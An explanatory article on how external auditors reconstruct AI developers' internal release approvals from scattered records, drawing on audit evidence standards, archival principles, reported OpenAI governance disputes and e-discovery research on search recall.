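# How external auditors reconstruct internal safety decisions from an organisation's scattered records

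## What a decision record is and why it can be hard to find

Organisations that run serious risks usually promise to check before they act, such as a bank before it makes a large loan, a drug company before it starts a trial, or an AI developer before it releases a new model. An external auditor is a person or body outside the organisation that checks its claims or conduct against evidence. Here the term includes investigators and reviewers as well as accountants, and their powers differ widely. When an auditor asks who approved a risky step, when, and on what evidence, often no single file contains the answer. The auditor has to find the pieces in chat, email, shared documents, tickets and machine logs, and put them in order.

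An auditor of an AI developer might ask whether the company released a particular model only after getting the approval that its safety framework requires.

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards and approvals. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has two such frameworks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, this duty also applies during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post, describes the approval process. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, such as approving the deployment or asking for more tests, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

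The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists to meet Californian and European law and adds two written records. The company writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding, and it puts the results of its risk assessment in a model report. So an auditor has four things to look for: a recommendation, a leadership decision, a justification and a report. The justification and report are written documents by definition, but the recommendation and decision can be made in a meeting and leave much less of a record.

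Checking a sign-off against a safety framework is difficult partly because frameworks change. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An auditor has to compare the sign-off with the text in force on the day of release, which may differ from the text on the website.

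"Release" also needs a precise definition, as GPT-4 shows. Microsoft said in a statement of its AI safety policies that the Deployment Safety Board it runs jointly with OpenAI reviews models before their first release or downstream deployment, and that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. But Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the same test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

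These accounts are compatible. The board may well have reviewed GPT-4, and some users in India may have had it before that review. An auditor who asks only whether a review took place will be told "yes" but won't learn which came first. To establish the order, she needs the date of the review and the date in the deployment log. Testimony or a magazine article can't substitute for those dates.

### The records and where they sit

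At least seven kinds of record could bear on the question. The locations below are typical ones, and any given company will differ.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | Where it usually sits | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | What the model could do, and which version staff tested | Evaluation database, code notebooks | Evaluation team |
| Risk assessment | How staff got from test results to a judgement of the danger | Shared document with comments and edit history | Safety team |
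| Meeting notes | Who attended, who objected, what they agreed | Shared document, calendar entry, a private notebook | Whoever took the notes |
| Chat thread | Doubts, late changes, the real sequence of events | Chat service, partly in private channels | IT department, participants |
| Sign-off | The name of the approver and the date | Ticket, email or signing tool | Release manager or executive's office |
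| Deployment log | When a given version began to serve users | Infrastructure logs | Engineering |
| Recorded exception | Who waived a required step, and why | Ticket, email, legal file | Legal or compliance team |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts a developer's information into four classes: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and the design of controls), operational (interviews, incident records and internal test outputs) and technical (model evaluations, logs and code). The classes are meant for a company's own audit department but suit an outsider just as well. The question about approval and release draws on all four, since the rule is in a policy, the reasoning is in a report, the objections may come out only in interviews, and the time of release is in a log. Gomez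 and colleagues add that technical information allows better assurance but carries more security risk, so a company may be slowest to hand over the log.

All seven rows of the table are decision records. A decision record is any record that shows what an organisation decided, who decided it, when, on what evidence or over what objections. One document rarely covers all of that. The form doesn't matter, and a two-word email from the right executive can be the whole approval. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audits the federal government, and its *Records Management* defines a record broadly, as information that officials create, send or receive in the course of government work. It also relays guidance from the National Archives that staff must keep emails that approve an action or record a decision. The same guidance can apply to instant messages.

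A custodian is the person or team that holds a given set of records. The system of record is the place an organisation designates as the authoritative home for a type of record, such as a ticketing tool for release approvals. Staff still put records wherever they happen to be working. When ANAO examined 33 contracts at Tourism Australia, the national tourism agency, it found that staff had kept records for 16 of them in email or other systems. An auditor who searched only the system of record would have an incomplete file for about half of those contracts.

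Auditors also care about when a record was made. A contemporaneous record dates from the event itself, while a later write-up depends on memory and sometimes on what its writer has come to need. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, shows the difficulty of working without a contemporaneous record. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and that the two men's accounts did not match. A jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and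 Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its original mission, so the verdict did not settle who was right about the review. A dated exception from the legal team, with a name on it, would have let Murati check the claim quickly. Without one, an outsider years later has only her testimony about the two conversations.

### One index or twenty searches

In a traditional archive, a researcher can look up a subject in the catalogue and get the description and shelf number of every matching file, including files she has no permission to open. This is catalogue-level search. She searches one index of descriptions that covers all of the organisation's files, instead of searching each store's contents separately.

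Something close to this exists in government. According to ANAO, a standing order of the Australian Senate requires agencies to table an indexed list of file titles every six months and publish it on their websites. The list covers all files on their policy-advising functions. A title gives little detail about a file, and an approval that stayed in someone's inbox will not have a file title. But an outsider who reads the list learns that a file exists and can request it by title.

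Suppose a company keeps its information in twenty stores, each with a separate login and its own search rules. The auditor first has to learn that all twenty exist. A search in any store returns only the documents that login has permission to open. If staff referred to the model by five different names over its life (a code name, a version number, a product name and two abbreviations), the auditor has a hundred searches to run. An empty result in one store is no evidence of what the next one contains, and there is no master list for checking that the final set is complete. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search found, is hard to estimate even in one collection, and harder when the auditor may not know how many collections there are.

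### Five reasons why a record does not turn up

People tend to call a record "missing" in at least five different situations, and these need different responses.

Sometimes nobody made a record. Australia's Department of Social Services set up a taskforce to coordinate the move from one welfare-card programme to another, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that a lack of meeting records had made it harder for senior leaders to oversee the work. If nobody took notes, an auditor can interview the people who were in the room, but she has to rely on their memories.

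In other cases, a record existed but someone deleted it. ANAO found that staff at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had on occasion improperly altered, disposed of or destroyed government records. Deletion is often innocent. Australian officials are allowed to routinely delete emails of little or no business value, unless the law requires them to keep them. Copies of a deleted record can also survive. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then on its board, compiled some seventy pages of material against Altman in 2023 and sent it to fellow directors as disappearing messages. *The New Yorker* still drew on the memos for its investigation in 2026. An auditor who learns that one copy is gone should ask who else received it.

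These two conditions can be hard to tell apart. At Australia's climate change department, records were missing for 31 per cent of the weekly senior executive meetings held between June 2022 and August 2023. ANAO attributed this to changes in IT systems and described the result as unrecorded decisions. The difference matters in practice because a backup might still hold minutes that were lost in a migration, unlike minutes that nobody could file in the first place.

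Sometimes a record exists, but nobody knows where it is. Tourism Australia could not retrieve the documentation for one procurement because it was in emails managed by an employee who had since left. A good search will find such emails if the mailbox is still on a server, but not if the agency wiped the account.

A record may also be known to exist but withheld. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, the law firm WilmerHale carried out a review. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents, and that the board had full confidence in Altman. The company released no written report, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. WilmerHale may have written a report that OpenAI withheld, or nobody may have written one. The first case calls for disclosure and the second for better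 record-making, so an outsider who doesn't distinguish them may ask for the wrong remedy.

How easily someone can find a decision record depends a lot on their position. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, according to reporting relayed by IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman had spoken of three enhancements to GPT-4 and that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved one. Both accounts are second-hand, but in each the paperwork existed and a director could get it by asking, whereas an outside reviewer with the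 same suspicion might have had no one to ask.

Finally, an auditor can find the record and not understand it. "Approved" in a chat thread is useless unless she knows which of three features the thread was about. Similarly, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts capabilities into High and Critical, while its Frontier Governance Framework uses Tiers 1 to 3, and the company warns that definitions may differ between the two. A note that a model "stays below the threshold" means little until the auditor knows which framework the writer meant.

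Better search can find a misplaced record. It helps only partly when a record lacks context, because it can find the surrounding messages and the right version of the policy but not what two colleagues understood without typing it. It does not help if nobody made a record, no copy survives, or the custodian refuses to hand it over. An empty results page looks the same whether the record was never made, deleted, misplaced or withheld. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs evidence from outside the search, such as a calendar entry for the meeting, a deletion log or a written refusal. In tracing, auditors start from such evidence and look for the record that should exist. Vouching is the reverse, where they start from a recorded claim and look for the evidence behind it.

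### Who is asking, and what they can demand

Search is no answer to a refusal, so a good deal depends on the auditor's legal position.

A financial auditor examines a company's accounts. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 gives this auditor the right to see the books at any time and to demand explanations from officers and employees. An auditor who does not get enough evidence can withhold a clean opinion, which investors notice. A state auditor such as the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) works for parliament and looks mainly at public bodies. Australia's Auditor-General Act 1997 lets the Auditor-General order people to produce documents and answer questions.

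Governments set up public inquiries after something has gone wrong. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 the chair can compel witnesses and documents, but only within terms of reference that a minister has set. Court-appointed examiners are used mostly in American bankruptcy cases. The court orders an investigation of the failed company's conduct and can authorise the examiner to subpoena records and question people under oath.

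In a voluntary review, the auditor gets only what the organisation agrees to provide. Most outside scrutiny of AI developers that goes beyond public information has been voluntary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, with the developer able to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They want auditors to have governance records and staff interviews as well as access to models, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit deserves. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but could rule out materially significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Outside assurance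 falls furthest short on questions like the one about approval and release. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that it covered whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

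## Standards of audit evidence and the steps of reconstructing a decision

An auditor has to decide when she has enough evidence and how far to trust it, whether she can compel documents or only ask for them. Financial auditors have written rules for this. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which national bodies adopt, sometimes with changes. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. American auditors of federal, state and local government programmes follow the Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors call the Yellow Book.

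These rules cover accounts and public programmes, not the release of AI models. A safety auditor can still borrow them, because she too must check an organisation's claims about its own conduct when that organisation holds most of the evidence.

### Enough evidence, and good enough

All three sets of rules require evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on evidence, sufficiency means quantity, and appropriateness means quality, which depends on how relevant and reliable the evidence is. The auditor needs more evidence where the risk of a serious error is higher, and less where each piece is better. But under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American counterpart, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, if ten employees all heard from the release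 manager that the safety team had approved a model, their statements all depend on the release manager's word.

The relevance of audit evidence depends on the direction of the test. IAASA illustrates this with the money a company owes its suppliers. To find out whether the company has overstated its debts, an auditor can check each debt recorded in its books. To find debts the company left out, she has to start instead from unpaid invoices, later payments or the suppliers' own statements. Checking the recorded debts is called vouching, and starting from the invoices is called tracing. In the same way, an auditor can confirm that every approval in a tracker is genuine and still miss a release that never had an approval.

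IAASA and the PCAOB rank sources of evidence in much the same order. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, since the outsider usually has less to gain from a particular answer. What the auditor observes directly is more reliable than what someone tells her, and an original is more reliable than a copy, because retelling or converting information can change it. Internal records are more reliable if the company has effective controls over how staff make and keep them. IAASA also ranks documents above oral evidence. For example, a written record made at the time of a meeting is more reliable than someone's later account of the discussion.

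For a model release, the deployment log would usually rank high as evidence because a machine writes it as each version goes live, but it ranks lower if any engineer can edit it. A screenshot of a chat approval is a copy, and someone may have cropped out the next message, so the auditor should ask for an export of the whole thread.

The ranking has exceptions. IAASA notes that an independent source may not know enough. An outside laboratory that tested an early version of a model, for example, may know nothing about the version the company released.

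When an auditor relies on information that the company produced, the PCAOB requires her to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them. A newer paragraph covers electronic information that the company received from someone else and passed on to the auditor. She must find out how the company received and handled the information, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls that would prevent modification. That paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the accountancy institute WICPA's notice *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). The same precaution makes sense when an outside evaluator's report on a model reaches the auditor through the developer. She can ask the evaluator for its own copy and compare the two.

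On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three international standards, including the one on audit evidence. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, explains that the main change would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, where they now only have to consider it. The proposal names five attributes to look at: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would not have to check the authenticity of every document. The IAASB's work plan, updated in March (IAASB, 2026), schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027, and it would apply about 18 months after approval.

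### How far an interview can stand in for a document

Interviews are usually the quickest way to learn what happened, but both standards limit their use. According to IAASA, inquiry alone ordinarily does not give enough evidence that a serious misstatement is absent or that a control worked. The PCAOB has a similar rule for inquiries of company staff. IAASA also notes that an interview may produce evidence of a misstatement, so the limit applies mostly to reassuring answers. A claim that a review was done needs support, but an admission that it was skipped, from the person responsible for it, is strong evidence because she gains nothing by saying so.

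PCAOB's *AS 1215* governs the auditor's own working papers, so it applies to an audited company only by analogy. If an auditor's file lacks proof that she carried out a step, she must show that she did with other persuasive evidence. An oral explanation alone isn't enough, but she may use one to clarify written evidence. Similarly, an interview about a safety decision can establish which of three features "approved" referred to in a chat thread, but it can't replace the thread. *Auditing Standard No. 3*, an earlier version of the same standard, came with an explanation that good files reduce "time-consuming, and sometimes inaccurate, oral explanations" of the work.

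The PCAOB also judges a file by whether an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could learn from it what the team did, what it concluded, who did and reviewed the work, and when. A company could apply the same test to its release decisions by asking whether a competent stranger could tell from the file alone who approved the model, on what evidence and on what date.

Auditors sometimes ask managers to confirm an oral answer in a signed statement. This makes the answer harder to change later, but it is still the company's own account. IAASA treats missing information as evidence in some cases, and gives a manager's refusal to provide such a statement as its example.

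### Provenance and original order

Audit standards help an auditor judge a record once she has it. Archivists have more experience finding records in a mass of unindexed material, and two of their principles are useful here.

Provenance means keeping together the records that one person or body created, separate from anyone else's. An archivist who wants to know why a ministry closed a hospital first works out which office was responsible for deciding on closures, then goes to that office's papers, rather than searching every ministry's records for the hospital's name. An auditor without an index can use the same method. If the safety framework makes a committee responsible for recommending a release, the auditor can start with the calendar, folders and inbox of the person who organised its meetings. This works even if the auditor doesn't know the model's code name, which a keyword search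 would require.

The principle of original order is to leave records as their creator arranged them, because the arrangement is also information. A risk assessment filed between the test results and a draft press release was probably part of the launch work. If a ticket series runs 411, 412, 414, the auditor knows to ask about 413. Many search tools lose this order by sorting results by date or relevance, which can separate a reply from the message it answers. An auditor should therefore ask for whole threads and folders as well as search results.

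Both principles are harder to apply to digital records than to paper. A shared document may have a dozen authors from four teams, and so no single origin. A chat database has no physical order. Metadata replaces the order of a paper file by recording details such as the thread a message belongs to, the edit history and the list of people with access. If an export drops the metadata, the auditor can read the words but cannot tell who was answering whom.

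### The procedure, step by step

The auditor begins by establishing what the decision was and when it took effect, using sources that the organisation did not prepare for the audit. A briefing written for the auditor may be accurate, but its author has already chosen what to include. For a model release, independent sources could be the deployment log, a public announcement or a customer's first bill for the new version. Much of the later work depends on the date, because it determines which version of the safety framework applied and who held which post.

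She then lists the records that the organisation's own rules require. For a release at OpenAI, this list would come from the company's two frameworks. It is important to write the list before searching, because an auditor who searches first tends to describe only the records she found and leave out the missing ones.

For each item on the list, the auditor works out which store should hold it, who the custodian is, and how long the store keeps its records. IAASA warns that some electronic information can no longer be retrieved after a time, so she may need to ask the organisation to keep it. If the chat service deletes messages after 90 days, she should make this request on the first day of the audit, before she knows which messages she wants.

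Auditors first interview custodians about where records are kept. Custodians usually answer these questions easily, because explaining how a team names its channels doesn't get anyone into trouble. They also supply the code names and abbreviations auditors need to search the records. Questions about the decision itself work better later, when auditors can show witnesses the documents and notice answers that don't fit them. However, memories fade and staff leave in the meantime, so if a witness is about to leave the company, it is better to ask her everything in the first interview.

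The auditor then searches the records, noting each query, the store she ran it in, her permissions and the number of results, so that someone else could repeat the search. She can also estimate how much the search missed by reading a random sample of the documents it did not return.

The auditor puts what she finds on a timeline and marks each entry as contemporaneous, retrospective (from a later write-up or an interview) or attested (supported only by a formal statement from the organisation). Without these marks, a reader could give a memo written after a scandal the same weight as a log entry made at the time.

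With the timeline in place, the auditor vouches the recorded approvals and traces from each independent sign of a release.

The auditors then log every gap, with its likely cause and their reason for thinking so. "No minutes; the calendar shows that the organiser cancelled the meeting" is a different finding from "no minutes; the organiser's account was deleted in June". Yellow Book auditors similarly divide a finding into the rule, what they found, its cause and its effect.

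Finally, the auditor raises conflicts in the evidence with the people involved. When two sources disagree, IAASA requires the auditor to determine what further checks would resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Some conflicts may have simple explanations, such as an approval that seems to come an hour after the release because it was recorded in a different time zone. It is best to question witnesses separately so that one account doesn't shape the next. Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. In practice, the company could see the timeline and challenge any entry, but it would not edit the findings. A good challenge may well require the auditor to search for more evidence.

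### Twelve releases and nine sign-offs

Suppose an AI developer's policy says that every release needs a prior sign-off in its approvals tracker. The deployment log shows 12 releases in a year and the tracker shows 9 sign-offs. (The company and the figures are invented.)

The auditor starts by vouching the nine. For each one, she checks that the approver had the authority on the date of the sign-off, and that the sign-off came before the release, names the version the company released, and cites test results that exist. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for the audit profession, warned that confirming a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. So she also looks for signs of real review, such as questions the approver asked and the answers they received. She finds no fault with any of the nine.

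If she stopped there, she could truthfully report that nine out of nine approvals were in order. A reader would probably take this to mean that the company follows its policy.

Tracing from the 12 releases gives a different result. Nine match the tracker. For two others, she finds approvals in a chat channel, each sent before the release by an authorised person and naming the right version. For the last, release 11, she finds no approval. Eleven of the 12 releases therefore have evidence of approval, but only nine have it where the policy requires.

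The company may want to add the two chat approvals to the tracker. The PCAOB's rule for late additions to an auditor's own file is a sensible model. It requires anyone who adds something to give the date, their name and the reason, and it forbids deleting what was there before. A backdated entry would destroy the evidence that the tracker had been incomplete.

The auditor also needs to check the figure of 12, because it comes from the company's own log. The auditor can compare the log with customer bills, release notes and the list of versions on the company's servers. If the bills show a thirteenth version in use in June, the company may have made a second release without approval. A limited test in one country, like the one that witnesses and journalists described for GPT-4 in India, might not appear in the log as a release.

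The auditor examined every release in the log, so she doesn't have to estimate anything about that population. If she had picked four releases because they looked suspicious, the PCAOB's rules would not let her project the results onto the other eight.

Release 11 is the difficult case. Suppose that the auditor's timeline for it looks like this.

| When | What the auditor found | Where | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
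| 2 March | Results of the safety tests | Evaluation database | Contemporaneous |
| 4 March, 14:00 | Invitation to a "release review" for six people | Calendar | Contemporaneous |
| 5 March, 09:10 | The version starts serving users | Deployment log | Contemporaneous |
| 20 March | Project summary with the line "review completed 4 March" | Shared document | Retrospective |
| September | The head of safety recalls approving the release aloud at the meeting | Interview | Retrospective |
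| October | Statement that every release that year had approval | Signed company letter | Attested |

The release may have been unapproved, or someone may have approved it without making a record. The three contemporaneous entries fit both explanations. An invitation shows that somebody planned a meeting, but not whether it took place or how it ended. The project summary is probably the best evidence for an approval, because its author wrote it months before the auditor's interviews, but "review completed" could also describe a review that ended in an objection. The head of safety may be right, but she has a reason to remember it that way. If the author of the October letter simply asked her, the letter adds almost no further evidence.

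More evidence could settle the matter. A second person from the meeting, interviewed separately, might remember the approval and a condition attached to it. The release manager might have written to a colleague on 5 March that he was going ahead without waiting for the safety team, which would be positive evidence of a breach. Without such evidence, the auditor can conclude that the company has not shown that it approved release 11, but not that it released the model without approval. She should also describe where she searched, since a record might exist in a store she did not reach.

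### What to report when the evidence is missing

In financial auditing, a scope limitation is an inability to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* lists three sources of it: circumstances outside the organisation's control, such as the destruction of its records; the nature or timing of the audit, as when the auditor is appointed too late to watch a stock count; and limits imposed by management. If the auditor can get adequate evidence another way, no scope limitation exists, so the missing tracker entries for the two chat approvals do not count as one.

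When management restricts access to evidence, the auditor first asks it to lift the restriction. If it refuses, she normally tells the board or whoever else oversees the company, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none, and the errors she could be missing are serious but limited in reach, she gives a qualified opinion, which is a clean opinion with a stated exception. If they could be both serious and pervasive, she withdraws from the audit where she can, and otherwise disclaims an opinion, which means stating that she can't give one. Whenever missing evidence changes her opinion, the report must explain why she couldn't get it.

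IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) defines effects as "pervasive" if they spread beyond particular items in the accounts, could make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or concern disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts. By analogy, one doubtful release out of 12 might be a small matter if it was a minor update, but a single gap could be pervasive if the release was the company's main product, used by nearly all of its customers.

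An auditor can issue an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, only with enough evidence to show serious and pervasive misstatement. Under the IAASB's rules, missing evidence alone never leads to an adverse opinion.

The American rules are similar. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client has significantly restricted the audit. The PCAOB also treats a company's record retention policy, even an innocent one, as a possible cause of a scope limitation, at least for matters whose outcome is still uncertain. When auditors qualify an opinion, they must base the exception on the possible effects of the missing evidence, not on the limitation itself, so that readers learn what might be wrong with the accounts.

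If the company in the example refused the auditor access to chat, three of the 12 releases would lack evidence of approval, and she could not tell that two of them were in order. Refusing would therefore make the company's record look worse. The company might still refuse if it knew that the chat channel contained something more damaging than a missing approval.

### Should an unexplained gap count against the organisation?

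An adverse inference is a rule that an unexplained absence counts against the organisation that should have kept the record. The main argument for it is that an organisation may otherwise benefit from refusing to provide records. The organisation wrote the policy, controls the record stores and can keep a sign-off with almost no effort, while an external auditor cannot create a record after the event. If gaps don't count against the organisation, a manager who expects an awkward decision has a reason to make it by phone and leave no written record.

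Auditors are themselves held to a similar rule. If an auditor's file does not show that she did the work, the PCAOB requires her to demonstrate that she did, and her word alone is not enough.

Courts are more cautious about lost records. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, carelessness is not enough for a judge to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. The judge must first find that the party intended to deprive the other side of their use.

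The objection to the rule is that it treats poor filing as misconduct. In the example, the auditor found two approvals in chat, which proves that this company's staff approve releases outside the tracker. Release 11 could easily have been approved aloud, so reporting it as unapproved would accuse the company of a safety failure on the basis of a known weakness in its filing.

How much a gap tells the auditor depends on how well the company usually files, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that, before looking, she thought 5 per cent of releases go out unapproved, and that an unapproved release never leaves an approval record. Let *r* be the chance that a real approval leaves a record she can find. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a release with no record was unapproved is

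0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − *r*)).

If the company files almost perfectly and *r* is 0.99, the probability that nobody approved the release is 84 per cent. It falls to about 34 per cent when *r* is 0.9, and to under 10 per cent when *r* is 0.5. The starting figure of 5 per cent is a guess, but the pattern holds for other values. A missing record is therefore strong evidence that nobody approved the release only when the company keeps good records.

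Treating the question purely as one of evidence gives the company with the worst files the most lenient reading. Drawing an adverse inference from poor records would remove that advantage, but the findings would often be false.

It is better to state two findings separately. The first is that the company did not keep the sign-off its policy requires for three of the 12 releases, which the auditor can prove without inferring anything about anyone's conduct. The second is that she could not establish whether anyone approved release 11. Separating them lets the report fault the company for its poor records without claiming to know what happened at the meeting. The PCAOB makes a similar distinction between auditors who did the work but failed to document it and auditors who can't show that they did it, with a different course of action for each.

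Separate findings have a weakness, because a company will readily accept a finding of poor record-keeping in place of a worse one if the record-keeping failure has no consequences. One remedy is to change the policy so that a release is unapproved unless a written approval exists beforehand. Release 11 would then be a breach whatever the head of safety said aloud. The auditor is also justified in drawing a stronger conclusion if she has evidence that somebody deleted messages after learning of the audit, or if the company refuses to hand over a store of records without giving a reason. Even then, she should report the deletion or refusal as fact and her conclusion as an inference.

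### Reasons that nobody had at the time

A reconstruction can also go wrong when the records are plentiful, because the auditor knows the outcome and the people who made the decision did not. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975 by giving people a description of a little-known historical conflict, telling some of them how it had ended, and asking them to judge how likely each possible ending had been. Those told an ending rated it as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. An auditor who knows that a model later caused harm will find warnings in test results that may have looked like noise when the decision was made. If the model caused no trouble, she may accept a thin review too easily.

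A subtler problem arises when the auditor constructs the rationale herself. The test results, risk assessment and approval can form a sensible argument for release even if nobody made that argument at the time. The approver may never have opened the risk assessment, and may have approved the release because the marketing team had booked a launch event. A timeline shows only that the documents existed, even though placing them side by side makes them look like steps in one person's reasoning.

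The auditor can guard against this by distinguishing what the approver had available, what they opened, and what reason they gave at the time. Access logs can often show whether someone opened a file before signing. The edit history can show what the risk assessment contained on 4 March, which matters if a colleague improved it on 15 March. In interviews, it helps to hold back the file until witnesses have said what they knew, since they too will build a tidy story from it.

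IAASA accepts that documents showing what somebody intended may be scarce, and suggests checking whether managers have done what they said they would in the past. If the head of safety says that she always reads the test results before approving a release, the auditor can check her access history for the other 11 releases. A consistent habit makes her account of release 11 more believable, though it doesn't prove it.

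The PCAOB requires auditors to keep information on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusions, and a team member who disagrees with the outcome should document the disagreement. According to the AUASB's summary, the IAASB's proposals would forbid audit work that favours confirming evidence or omits contrary evidence. For a release decision, an engineer's unanswered objection in a chat thread may show what people were thinking better than a polished memo written the following month. If no record from the time contains a reason for the decision, the auditor should report that the reason is unknown, even if she can think of a good one.

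## Experiments on how much a document search misses

An auditor who finds no approval for a release has to judge whether the record is absent or her search was poor. Most of the evidence on how well searches work comes from lawsuits. In American civil cases each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other asks for, and the rules treat an incomplete answer as a failure to answer. Lawyers and computer scientists therefore have a practical reason to test search methods, and they usually report two measures:

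recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents found

A searcher can work out precision by reading her results, but to work out recall she has to estimate how many relevant documents she has not seen.

### The lawyers who thought they had three quarters

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports a test on the documents a company's lawyers were using to defend a large lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages. IBM's STAIRS program made every word searchable and let users combine words in a search, for instance to find two words in the same sentence.

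The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, which two paralegals who knew the case turned into searches. The lawyer who made the request graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further rounds as she liked. A search ended only when she stated in writing that she was satisfied, meaning she thought it had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set that level as the minimum their defence needed.

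Blair and Maron then had to estimate what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2 per cent of the documents in the collection were relevant, so a random sample of the whole would have needed to be very large. They instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing that these were not ordinary search results. This method can't count relevant documents in the rest of the unretrieved material, so its recall figures are upper limits.

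Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, average recall was 20 per cent. (They used the other 11 to check their sampling and to control for bias.) The best search found 78.7 per cent of the relevant documents and the worst 2.8 per cent. Average precision was 79 per cent, which may explain the lawyers' confidence, since most of the documents they saw were relevant and they never saw the ones the searches missed. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a later experiment in which most participants thought they had found 51 to 60 per cent of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7 per cent.

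Having the lawyers do the searching themselves didn't clearly help. On five requests, their average recall was 15.2 per cent against the paralegals' 10.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The computer scientist Gerard Salton disputed the pessimistic reading. According to Grossman and Cormack, Salton (1986) argued that the searchers could have raised recall by broadening their queries or using the program's ranking feature, though this would have returned more irrelevant results. He is probably right that the technology could have found more than 20 per cent of the relevant documents. But the searchers believed they had already passed 75 per cent, so they had no reason to accept more irrelevant results. An auditor with much better software can also overestimate how much a search has found.

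### One accident, many names

Recall was low mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with the relevant names. Blair and Maron later found documents that called it an "event", "incident", "situation", "problem" or "difficulty", often without naming anyone. The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there.

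People who criticised what had happened tended to write "accident", while those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". The missed documents were therefore not a random sample. An auditor who searches for "unapproved release" may similarly find complaints about the release but miss the messages of the people who arranged it.

Technical names caused similar problems. A search for "trap correction" missed documents that called the same thing "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". The system's inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and staff who tested it in another city wrote about the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped because they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that led to relevant documents.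 Searches also missed documents because of misspellings such as "guage".

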